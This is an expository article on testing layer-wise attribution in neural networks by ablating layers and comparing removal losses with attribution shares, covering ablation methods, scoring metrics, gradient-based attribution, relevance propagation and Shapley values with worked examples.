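# Checking explanations of neural networks by removing layers and comparing attribution shares

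## Layers, attribution and what makes an explanation faithful

An attribution method explains a neural network's output by dividing the credit for it among parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence, or parts of the network itself. The result is usually a list of scores or a coloured picture, and its appearance doesn't show whether it is right. One way to test an attribution is to remove the network's layers one at a time, measure how much worse the network performs without each, and check whether the layers whose removal hurts performance most also receive the most credit.

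### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network transforms lists of numbers in layers. Each layer takes in a list, combines its numbers using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The network ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A language model has a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

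In the older design the layers form a plain chain, so that three layers compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) from an input x. Such chains are hard to train once they grow long. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, lengthened a chain from 18 to 34 layers and saw its error on a standard set of photographs rise from 27.94% to 28.54%. Their remedy was the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it back at the other side:

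output = input + what the layer adds, or y = x + f(x).

The layer now has to learn only a correction to what it received. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are built the same way; *The Hydra Effect* (2023) classes the usual kind as a special case of residual networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout. The model first converts each token to a list of numbers, its embedding. A series of blocks follows, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part. Both parts take their input from a running sum, which the paper calls the residual stream, and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A last step converts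 the stream into logits. "Layer" here means one whole block, though some studies remove the attention and feed-forward parts separately.

Because the stream is a sum, removing a layer's contribution turns y = x + f(x) into y = x, which the next layer can still use as input. A plain chain has no path around a removed layer, so the next layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested both kinds of network on small colour photographs. Deleting any single layer of a 15-layer chain reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network of 54 blocks, most deletions had no noticeable effect, and deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image reduced accuracy only slightly. Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting routes from input to output. A chain has only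 one, so any deletion breaks it. In a residual network, data can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

Some recent models depart from the single running sum. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier language models increasingly use several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the update for one such model as X′ = BX + C·f(AX), where X holds all the streams, A forms the layer's input from them, C spreads its output over them and B mixes them with one another. We can still remove a layer by dropping its term, but this leaves BX, a mixture of the streams, instead of the unchanged input. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces the equal weighting of all earlier outputs with learned weights that vary with the input. Kimi has since used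 this design in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Removing a layer from a model of this kind also requires deciding what to do with the weight its output used to receive.

### Credit for the input and credit for the layers

Most attribution methods deal with the input. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the task as dividing credit or blame for a single prediction among the input's features, with one number for each. Often the method compares the prediction with one for a reference input, such as an all-black image, and the scores add up to the difference. The researcher chooses the reference and much else about the method, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. Explanations need to be tested because methods can disagree considerably about the same prediction. In a comparison of six methods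 cited in the survey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order, around 0 means unrelated orders, and −1 means reversed order.

The same calculation can be applied to the layers inside a network. Each layer gets a score for its part in the output, and its attribution share is that score divided by the total over all layers. In *LAYA* (Vessio, 2025), the network itself produces the shares. An added output stage blends the results of all the layers using weights that sum to one, and Vessio treats each weight as a measure of how much its layer contributed.

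A per-layer share therefore shows how much of the credit goes to a layer, but not which words or pixels mattered. If layer 9 of a scan classifier has a share of 30%, a doctor can't tell from that whether the classifier relied on the tumour or on a ruler beside it.

An attribution share is also not, by itself, a prediction of what happens when someone interferes with the network. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal effect for this reason. A causal effect is the change in the output under an intervention, while most attribution methods compute a quantity that equals a causal effect only under further assumptions. Removing a layer is an intervention, so comparing shares with removal losses means comparing two different kinds of quantity. Much of the dispute over these checks comes from this difference.

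### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, but their paper is the usual reference for it.

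An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. For example, a judge might see a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assume the explanation gives the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation helped them does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge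 would not need the explanation.

The remaining option is to test the model. A common test for explanations of the input is erasure, which means deleting the words that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. Layer removal applies the same idea inside the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness judged by degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They apply the same standard to models with built-in explanations, which include designs like Vessio's, and Vessio does test the weights.

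### The two checks

The first check removes one layer's contribution at a time from a trained network, either by skipping the layer or by substituting a neutral output, and restores each layer before removing the next. The resulting drop in a chosen quantity, such as the logit of the correct answer, is that layer's removal loss. The second check compares the removal losses with the attribution shares to see whether the layers with the largest losses also have the largest shares.

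Suppose three layers together raise the logit of the correct answer by 10, with layer 1 adding 5, layer 2 adding 3 and layer 3 adding 2. An attribution that matches these contributions gives the layers shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The table shows the removal losses in two versions of the network.

| Layer | Adds to the logit | Attribution share | Removal loss, version A | Removal loss, version B |
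|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 2 |

In version A, each layer adds the same amount whatever the others do, so the losses are exactly proportional to the shares and the rank correlation is 1. Version B is the same except that layer 3 adds 6 instead of 2 when layer 1 is missing. Removing layer 1 then lowers the total by only 1, since the remaining layers still supply 9 of the 10, and the rank correlation drops to −0.5. The attribution is still as accurate in B as in A, because layer 1 does add 5 in the intact network.

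Vessio's evaluation follows this pattern on real networks. For each image, it masks one layer's representation at a time, records the fall in the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and computes the rank correlation between those falls and the attribution scores. Vessio calls the average of these correlations "faithfulness". Version B shows why this average alone is not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful.

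### Functional independence

Layers are functionally independent when removing one leaves the effect of the others unchanged. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the layers in the set S are in place. Layer i is independent of the rest if the gain from adding it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is the same for every set S of other layers. When this holds for every layer, the losses from removing each layer on its own add up to the difference in score between the full network and the network with no layers. Each layer then makes a fixed contribution, which can be measured by removing it, and a sound attribution of the same score has to match that value. Only in this case is it easy to interpret a comparison of removal losses with attributions, because a mismatch is then evidence against the attribution and a match is evidence for it.

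The residual connection makes layers removable, but it does not make them independent. Two layers are enough to see this. With both in place the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)); without the first it is x + f₂(x). The difference is

f₁(x) + [ f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x) ].

The first term is what layer 1 added. The bracket is the change in layer 2's output when layer 1 is removed, which must be zero if the layers are independent. In version B the corresponding bracket, for layer 3, was 2 − 6 = −4, so removing a layer that had contributed 5 caused a loss of only 1.

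How often interactions between components are close to zero in real networks is an empirical question. Veit and colleagues found that error in a residual network rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, and was still about 0.2 with ten of the 54 gone. They took this as a sign that the routes through the network do not depend strongly on each other. Kadem and Zheng (2026) are more pessimistic about transformers. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, they write that independence frequently fails because components interact through the residual stream and later ones compensate for what is missing. Their clearest example is redundancy. If two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect, so tests that remove one at a time will rate both as unimportant.

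*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) measured something of this kind in small four-layer transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. It looked at parts of the network that a gradient-based score ranked far higher than single removals did, mostly attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Removing one of these parts lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye presents this as a fourteenfold excess, which overstates it, because if the effects were independent, the joint loss would equal the sum of the separate losses, not their average. Ye counts only three or four such heads per network, so the sum would be roughly 11 points, still far below 43.8.

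Some of that gap may come from measuring accuracy, which changes only when the top answer changes. If the correct answer leads by 4 logits and two layers each contribute 3 to that lead, removing either layer leaves the answer correct and removing both makes it wrong, even though their contributions add. Whether layers are independent therefore depends on the quantity measured.

Researchers disagree about whether attribution shares should match the losses from removing layers. Some think they should because both estimate a layer's importance, and Vessio's score is based on this view. Others think the two measure different effects, because a loss includes the response of later layers and a share need not. When that response offsets some of the damage, it is called self-repair. If Ye's result is typical, though, removing one layer at a time is the wrong experiment, and layers must be tested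 together.

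## How a layer is removed and the loss measured

Researchers have to decide what replaces each removed layer and how to score the damaged model's output, whether they remove layers one at a time or together. Both choices can change which layers look important, so a removal loss is hard to interpret without knowing them.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of inputs for the task of interest, such as a thousand school mathematics problems.
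2. Run the intact model on each input x and record the chosen measure, m(x).
3. Ablate layer i, leave everything else alone, run the same inputs and record the measure again, m₋ᵢ(x).
4. Put layer i back and repeat step 3 for the next layer.
5. For each layer, average the drop over the inputs:

loss(i) = average over x of [ m(x) − m₋ᵢ(x) ]

No retraining takes place. Every other layer keeps its weights and runs on whatever now reaches it.

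The measure can compare the damaged model's output with the correct answer or with the intact model's own answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact model's answer. This suits the testing of explanations, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Most studies of language models use the correct answer instead, which means the loss can be negative. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) searched for layers that language models do better without. Dropping one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, raised its accuracy on a set of harder school mathematics problems from 39.0% to 59.0%, a removal loss of −20 points. That layer evidently had a large effect on the intact model's answers, many of them wrong, so an attribution of those answers could rightly give it a large share, even though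 it would rank near the bottom by removal loss.

### What takes the layer's place

An intact layer turns the residual stream x into x + f(x). There are four standard ways to ablate it.

| Method | What the next layer receives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | x | Everything the layer added |
| Zero ablation | x + 0 | Everything the layer added |
| Mean ablation | x + the layer's average output over many inputs | Whatever varied from input to input |
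| Resample ablation | x + the layer's output on another input | The same, with another input's details in its place |

In a residual network, skipping a layer has the same effect as zeroing its output. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights and biases in a layer's attention and feed-forward parts to zero, which leaves only the residual connection. In a plain chain of layers, skipping a layer passes on the previous layer's output, but zeroing its output passes on only zeros, so the input is lost.

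Mean and resample ablation remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. If every input asks in English for the capital of some country, a layer's average output can still encode that the question is in English and about a capital, but not which country it names. The same layer's output would encode much less if averaged over a broad mixture of text, so the choice of inputs is part of the definition of the ablation.

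Zero and mean ablation give the most different results for a layer that adds a constant. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of an output that always lies between 100 and 102. In a simpler version, a network answers yes-or-no questions. When the stream reaches layer 5, one of its numbers is +1 if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Layer 5 adds 100 to that number for every question. The last step subtracts 100 and answers yes if the result is positive.

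| | After layer 5 (yes / no) | After the last subtraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 101 / 99 | 1 / −1 | 100% |
| Layer 5 zeroed | 1 / −1 | −99 / −101 | 50% |
| Layer 5 set to its mean | 101 / 99 | 1 / −1 | 100% |

The network answers no to every question when layer 5 is zeroed, so the layer is indispensable under zero ablation. Its removal loss under mean ablation is exactly zero. Both results are correct, because the network needs the constant that layer 5 supplies, but the layer computes nothing about the question. An engineer could delete the layer and the final subtraction together without changing any answer. Zero ablation tests whether the network works without the layer's output, while mean ablation tests whether it uses anything in that output that depends on the input.

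In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) chose mean ablation for this reason. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the last plus a constant. Replacing the outputs of the middle layer's attention heads with their averages raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that those outputs hardly depend on the input. But the error doubled, so this conclusion relies on treating both figures as close to zero.

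Mean ablation can replace a layer's output with a value that the layer never produces. The glossary gives the example of outputs that always lie on a circle, whose average is the centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem because every replacement is an output that the layer produced on some input. A single replacement is weak evidence, however, so *The Hydra Effect* recommends averaging the effects of many. This average would equal the effect of mean ablation if everything after the layer were linear, but the later layers of a real network are not. A resampled output can also push the model towards the answer for the input it came from, so that the loss reflects misleading information as well as missing information. Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, reduces this problem by searching for the constant that increases the loss least.

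How much the choice of replacement matters varies between experiments. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Their standard for comparison was a more targeted ablation, which inserts a component's output on the same sentence with different names. The ranking's correlation with that standard was 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and only 0.590 for zero ablation. The choice mattered less in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where zeroing the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for school mathematics lowered performance by 40.6% and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3%. This gap is smaller than the spread between random subsamples of the data. *On the importance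 of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing units in image networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, the opposite of what the constant-layer example would suggest. No replacement does the least damage in every case, and a ranking of layers is more convincing if other replacements give a similar one.

### Choosing a measure

Researchers usually score the output by a logit, a probability or accuracy. The same damage can produce quite different losses depending on which measure they use. The table shows one layer that adds 3 logits to the correct answer's lead on each of three questions, each with two possible answers.

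| Question | Lead with the layer | Lead without it | Loss in logits | Loss in probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 points | stays right |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | 61.2 points | right to wrong |
| C | −1 | −4 | 3 | 25.1 points | stays wrong |

Only the loss in logits shows that the layer has the same effect on both questions. The change in probability exaggerates its effect on question B, where the model was nearly undecided, and accuracy changes only on B. On a set of questions like A, removing the layer would lower the logit by 3 every time without changing accuracy.

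Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference, meaning the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so a layer can easily shift the difference by a fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can make a real contributor look unimportant because its effect crosses no threshold, or attribute the whole effect to whichever contributor pushes the result over the threshold. The logit difference can also mislead, because it falls both when the correct answer's logit drops and when the wrong answer's rises, so they advise checking the two logits separately. Once the model has run, calculating several measures takes almost no extra compute.

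Accuracy also has a floor, because a model that has lost an ability can still guess. On questions with four options, guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. If the intact model scores 60%, removing a layer can't lower accuracy by much more than 35 points, and all the layers whose removal brings accuracy to the floor look equally important. In the 15-layer chain that Veit and colleagues tested, every deletion brought accuracy to the floor, so the losses give no ranking to compare with the attribution shares.

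The loss is also hard to measure when the intact model already scores near the floor. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports the percentage of performance that models retain after skipping layers, and notes that these percentages are mostly sampling noise where the intact accuracy is 10% or less. For example, a model whose accuracy goes from 4% to 6% would be recorded as retaining 150% of its performance.

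The scoring method can change which layers appear to matter, even on the same set of questions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they scored the models by the probabilities assigned to the possible answers, the losses came mostly from removing the earliest layers. When they had the models write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. They conclude that probability-based scoring badly understates how fragile the models are. That is fair if the aim is to shrink a model for use, but writing an answer also takes abilities that picking one does not, such as staying coherent and following the expected format, and a layer may matter only for those. Losses compared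 with attribution shares must measure the same quantity as the shares, so if the shares divide up the logit of an answer, the losses should be losses in that logit.

### Averaging, noise and cost

Losses measured on a sample of inputs are estimates. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when measured on 1,000 questions, and 2.8 on 200. Using the same questions for every layer removes part of the noise, but layers whose losses differ by only a point or two are still hard to rank. If two of 32 layers cause large losses when removed and the other 30 cause almost none, the rank correlation between loss and attribution share depends mainly on the order of those 30, which may be little more than chance.

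Language models also add noise if they choose each token at random from the likely ones. Nepal and colleagues sampled this way, so even the intact model could answer a question differently on a second run. A control helps show how large a loss must be to be meaningful. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered the school mathematics score by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 across subsamples. Naim and colleagues found that their choice of layers to drop stopped changing once they used more than about 500 examples.

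Averaging the loss over inputs can also hide a layer's effect. A layer that raises the correct logit by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average loss of zero. Vessio's evaluation avoids this by comparing losses with shares for each image separately.

Testing L layers on N inputs takes N runs of the intact model and N more for each layer, or (L + 1) × N in all. For 32 layers and 1,000 questions that is 33,000 runs, and resampling with ten replacements per question raises it to 321,000. Each run is one forward pass if the measure is the probability of a single token. Layers below the ablated one give the same output as before, so a program can store their results and save about half the computation. If the model has to write out a solution, every token takes its own pass. Nepal and colleagues needed between 4 and 11 hours on one data-centre GPU for each full set of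 single-layer removals. That is a short time by the standards of the field, but it rises steeply once researchers start removing layers in combination.

### From image networks to language models

Veit and colleagues began the practice of deleting layers from trained residual networks in 2016. Their finding that most deletions made no noticeable difference also held for a 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, although the blocks that shrink the image mattered more there. They did not use any of the training methods that drop layers at random, so the networks had not been trained to cope with missing layers. When they swapped blocks around in a trained network, the error rose only gradually. They measured all of this by classification error, so a deletion with no noticeable effect may still have lowered the correct logit on many images.

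Language models were less uniform. Nepal and colleagues zeroed each layer in turn in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024 that are small by current standards. They tested four versions of each: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks were 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

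A few layers stood out in mathematics. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 from the Llama models, cut accuracy by 60–80%. The same layers were critical in nearly every version and at every level of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the pattern forms in the original training and survives any later training. No layer stood out on the trivia questions, where the largest drops were only 10–30%. That range presumably excludes the first layer or two, since the models could not write coherent text without them.

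The damaged models made arithmetic mistakes in otherwise clear solutions. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must work out how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The intact Qwen model answers 5. Without layer 23, it still sets out clear steps and correctly calculates 0.4 pages per minute, but then gives 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 and finishes with 30 hours. Nepal and colleagues also removed the two parts of each layer separately. At Qwen's layer 23, both parts contributed to the damage, while at Llama's layer 18 nearly all of it came from the feed-forward part.

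This is good evidence that removal losses depend on the task, but the contrast between mathematics and trivia may be partly due to the scoring. A mathematics solution fails if any step fails. If a model gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, it solves 82% of problems; at 85% per step, it solves 20%. On one-step questions, the same damage would lower accuracy by 13 points instead of 62. The trivia scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

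Two other studies help to separate the effect of the task from that of the scoring. Song and colleagues scored several tasks by probabilities alone, all on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had to look up a value in a list, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing later ones had almost no effect. The pattern was similar when the model had to choose the most likely ending for an everyday scene, with losses of up to 30 points. On multiple-choice mathematics, the losses were at most about 6 points, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy. So the pattern changes with the task even when the scoring stays the same, though the change is much smaller than the collapse that Nepal and colleagues saw.

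In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the models did not have to write out a solution. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply lowered both the log-probability of the correct token and the share of problems the model got right. This shows that removing layers damages arithmetic itself, and that the losses in mathematics do not come only from errors accumulating over a long solution. In longer tasks, removing certain single layers badly hurt mathematics and programming but mostly left the summarising of news articles intact. The critical layers differed between model families.

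Task scores can also miss damage. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 of a third model, Mistral 7B, the model gave valid answers but then rambled, with no corresponding drop in its scores. The loss from removing a layer therefore depends on the task, the inputs and the measure. To test an attribution, researchers need to measure the loss on the inputs that the attribution explains.

### Removing a part and training without it

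Researchers also use a layer's "importance" to mean how well a model could do if it had never had that layer. To measure this, they have to train a new model without the layer.

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) did this with the feed-forward parts in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained language models of 12, 24 and 40 layers from scratch, leaving the feed-forward part out of some layers and enlarging it in the rest to keep the total number of weights the same. The most reliable arrangement kept feed-forward parts only in the middle 70% of layers. A 40-layer model with 1.2 billion weights had none in its first six and last six layers, yet it scored 1.29% better than the standard design on average over eight measures. The gain is small, but the result shows that a model can learn to do without feed-forward parts in its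 first and last layers.

When Nepal and colleagues removed the feed-forward part from a single early layer of a model that had been trained with it, layer 1 in Qwen or layer 2 in Llama, the model failed completely. The models in the two studies differ in size and training, so the comparison is rough, but the results don't conflict. Other layers can take over the work of a missing part during training, but in a finished model the later layers have already adapted to what the early ones supply.

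Only losses measured before any retraining can count for or against an attribution, because an attribution explains one particular set of weights and retraining changes them. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a group of layers from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of GSM8K problems it solved fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then trained the reduced model on solutions that the intact model had written, and its score rose to 51.5%. The drop to 0.9% reflects how much the original model relied on those layers together, while the score after retraining mainly shows how much of the lost ability the remaining layers could relearn.

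## How attribution is divided among layers

Like a removal loss, an attribution share depends on the researcher's choices, particularly the choice of method. Methods differ in how they divide credit for an effect that several layers produce together, so they can assign different shares to the layers of the same network without any of them being wrong.

### Two layers that double the stream

Suppose a residual network's stream is a single number. The input is 1, and each of two layers adds a copy of whatever reaches it. Layer 1 adds 1, which brings the stream to 2. Layer 2 adds 2, which brings it to 4, the output. Those 4 units come from the four routes through the network, one unit each:

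| Route | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Around both layers | 1 |
| Through layer 1 only | 1 |
| Through layer 2 only | 1 |
| Through both layers | 1 |

Without layer 1, the input reaches layer 2 unchanged and the output is 2. Without layer 2, the stream stays at 2. Removing either layer therefore lowers the output by 2, because it removes the layer's own unit and also the unit that needs both layers. Attribution methods differ on this network mostly in how they assign credit for that shared unit.

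### Direct effects and gradients

Direct logit attribution credits each layer with what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Write the final stream as X = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_L, the embedding plus the layers' outputs. A transformer normalises this stream before computing the logits: it subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ and multiplies by learned weights w. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, give the score of part k for token t as

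score(k) = cₖ · dₜ, where dₜ = (w / σ) ⊙ (uₜ − ū).

Here uₜ is the list of output weights for token t, ū is the average of those lists over the whole vocabulary, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Subtracting ū makes the score measure how much the layer raises token t relative to other tokens.

This is the layer's direct effect, since every other layer's output stays the same. In the doubling network, the direct contributions are 1 for the input, 1 for layer 1 and 2 for layer 2. The shared unit counts toward layer 2 because layer 2 added it to the stream.

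As Chen and colleagues point out, the method misses any influence that passes through later components. A layer whose output matters only because later layers use it scores zero. The method also misses a layer's effect on σ, because the formula takes σ from the intact run. If a layer doubles σ by adding large numbers that have nothing to do with token t, it halves every other layer's contribution but still scores zero itself.

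Gradient times activation includes the response of later layers. The gradient of the output measure m with respect to a layer's output fᵢ is the rate at which m changes as fᵢ changes, with everything downstream recomputed. The score is

score(i) = fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ.

This is a first-order estimate of the total effect of zeroing the layer's output, and it assumes that the rate of change at fᵢ stays the same all the way down to zero. To estimate the effect of replacing the output with r instead, we use (fᵢ − r) in place of fᵢ. In the doubling network, each unit of layer 1's output adds 2 to the final output, and each unit of layer 2's output adds 1. The scores are therefore 1 × 2 = 2 for layer 1 and 2 × 1 = 2 for layer 2. They equal the removal losses exactly because the network is linear.

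In real networks the estimate can fail badly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied it in language models under the name attribution patching. Its attraction is speed, since two forward passes and one backward pass score every component on a pair of prompts, whereas real replacements need a forward pass for each component. They found two ways in which it misses important components:

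- **Saturation.** If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its inputs do almost nothing and the gradient is close to zero. A full replacement could still move the attention elsewhere.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component's direct effect is +10 and its effect through later layers is −9.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second part by just 1%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

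The estimate can also be too high. If a later unit computes max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.1, its output is 0.1. Zeroing y lowers that output by 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1.

### Gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over many intermediate inputs. It starts from a reference input x′, called the baseline, and moves to the real input x in a straight line, x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), as α goes from 0 to 1. For an output F, the score of input number d is

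IG_d = (x_d − x′_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x(α))/∂x_d dα.

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to units inside the network, and named the result conductance:

Cond(y) = Σ_d (x_d − x′_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂x_d dα.

The formula measures how much of the input's credit flows through unit y. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it. By the chain rule, the sum of (x_d − x′_d) · ∂y/∂x_d over all the inputs is just dy/dα, the rate at which y changes along the path. So

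Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα.

In practice, a program takes n steps along the path, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in y since the previous step, and adds up the products. A layer's score is the sum of these totals over all the numbers in its output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues show the benefit of conductance with an example similar to this one. A network computes y = 2x and then caps the result at 1. When x = 1, y is 2, which is above the cap, so the output's gradient with respect to y is zero, and so is gradient times activation. But along the path from x = 0 to x = 1, the gradient is 1 while y rises from 0 to the cap. The conductance of y is therefore 1, which is also how much the output would drop if y were removed.

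Conductance accumulates total effects as the input changes from the baseline to its real value, whereas removing a layer shows the effect on the real input alone. Evidence from 2018 suggests that gradient times activation can be closer to the effect of removal. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters with the highest conductance for each of 100 photographs and removed them one at a time from an image classifier. The resulting losses had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.79 with conductance. They regard this as an artefact, because removing one small part is much like taking a gradient. But that resemblance is an advantage if the purpose is to predict the effects of single removals.

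### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output's whole value as relevance and passes it back through the network one step at a time. The simplest rule splits each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a layer adds its output f to the residual stream x, and the sum y = x + f has relevance R, the rule assigns R · f/(x + f) to the layer's output and R · x/(x + f) to the stream that bypassed the layer.

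In the doubling network, the output has a relevance of 4. Layer 2 supplied half of the output, so it receives 2, and the stream that bypasses it receives the other 2. Layer 2 then passes its 2 back to its input, so the stream below it again has a relevance of 4. Layer 1 supplied half of that stream, so it also receives 2.

Transformers contain steps that proportional splitting does not cover, such as multiplying attention weights by values. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent versions treat these steps. RelP treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, so all the credit goes to the values. AttnLRP gives half the credit for each product to each factor, so some also goes back to whatever determined the attention weights. RelP is equivalent to gradient times activation with an altered backward pass, so its scores estimate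 the total effect of zeroing a layer in a simplified network where the attention weights stay fixed.

### Shapley values and learned weights

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the L layers, and v(S) is again the score with only the layers in S in place. The value for layer i is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

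This is the average gain from restoring layer i, taken over every order in which the layers could return. Each layer keeps its usual place in the network; only the order of restoring them varies. For the doubling network there are two orders:

| Order of restoring | Output at each stage | Gain from layer 1 | Gain from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | 1 → 2 → 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2, then layer 1 | 1 → 2 → 4 | 2 | 1 |
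| Average | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each layer gets its own unit and half of the shared unit. The two values add up to 3, which is the full network's output minus its output with no layers. The remaining 1 belongs to the input. If we count the input as a third player, the values become 7/3 for the input and 5/6 for each layer, because the layers produce nothing without the input.

Sarpong and Commey write that the value function, v, is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods for inputs. For layers, v depends on what replaces a removed layer, just as a removal loss does. Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model once for every subset of layers, which is about 4.3 billion runs per input for a 32-layer model, so in practice researchers have to estimate the values from samples.

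Learned mixing weights, such as those in Vessio's output stage, are a different kind of quantity. The stage computes

blend = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · gᵢ(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the representation after layer i, gᵢ converts it to a common format, and the weights αᵢ(x) change with the input. The weight αᵢ is part of the model's real computation, but it estimates neither a direct nor a total effect. What a representation contributes depends on its content as well as its weight. If two of them push towards the answer by 1 and 5, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they contribute 0.7 and 1.5, so the one with the smaller weight contributes more. Each representation also builds on the ones before it. If the doubling network had such an output stage and put all the weight on the representation after layer 2, the shares would be 0% and 100%, yet removing layer 1 would still cost 2.

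### Correct scores, different shares

The table shows the results for the doubling network. Conductance and relevance here apply to what each layer adds, with a baseline input of zero.

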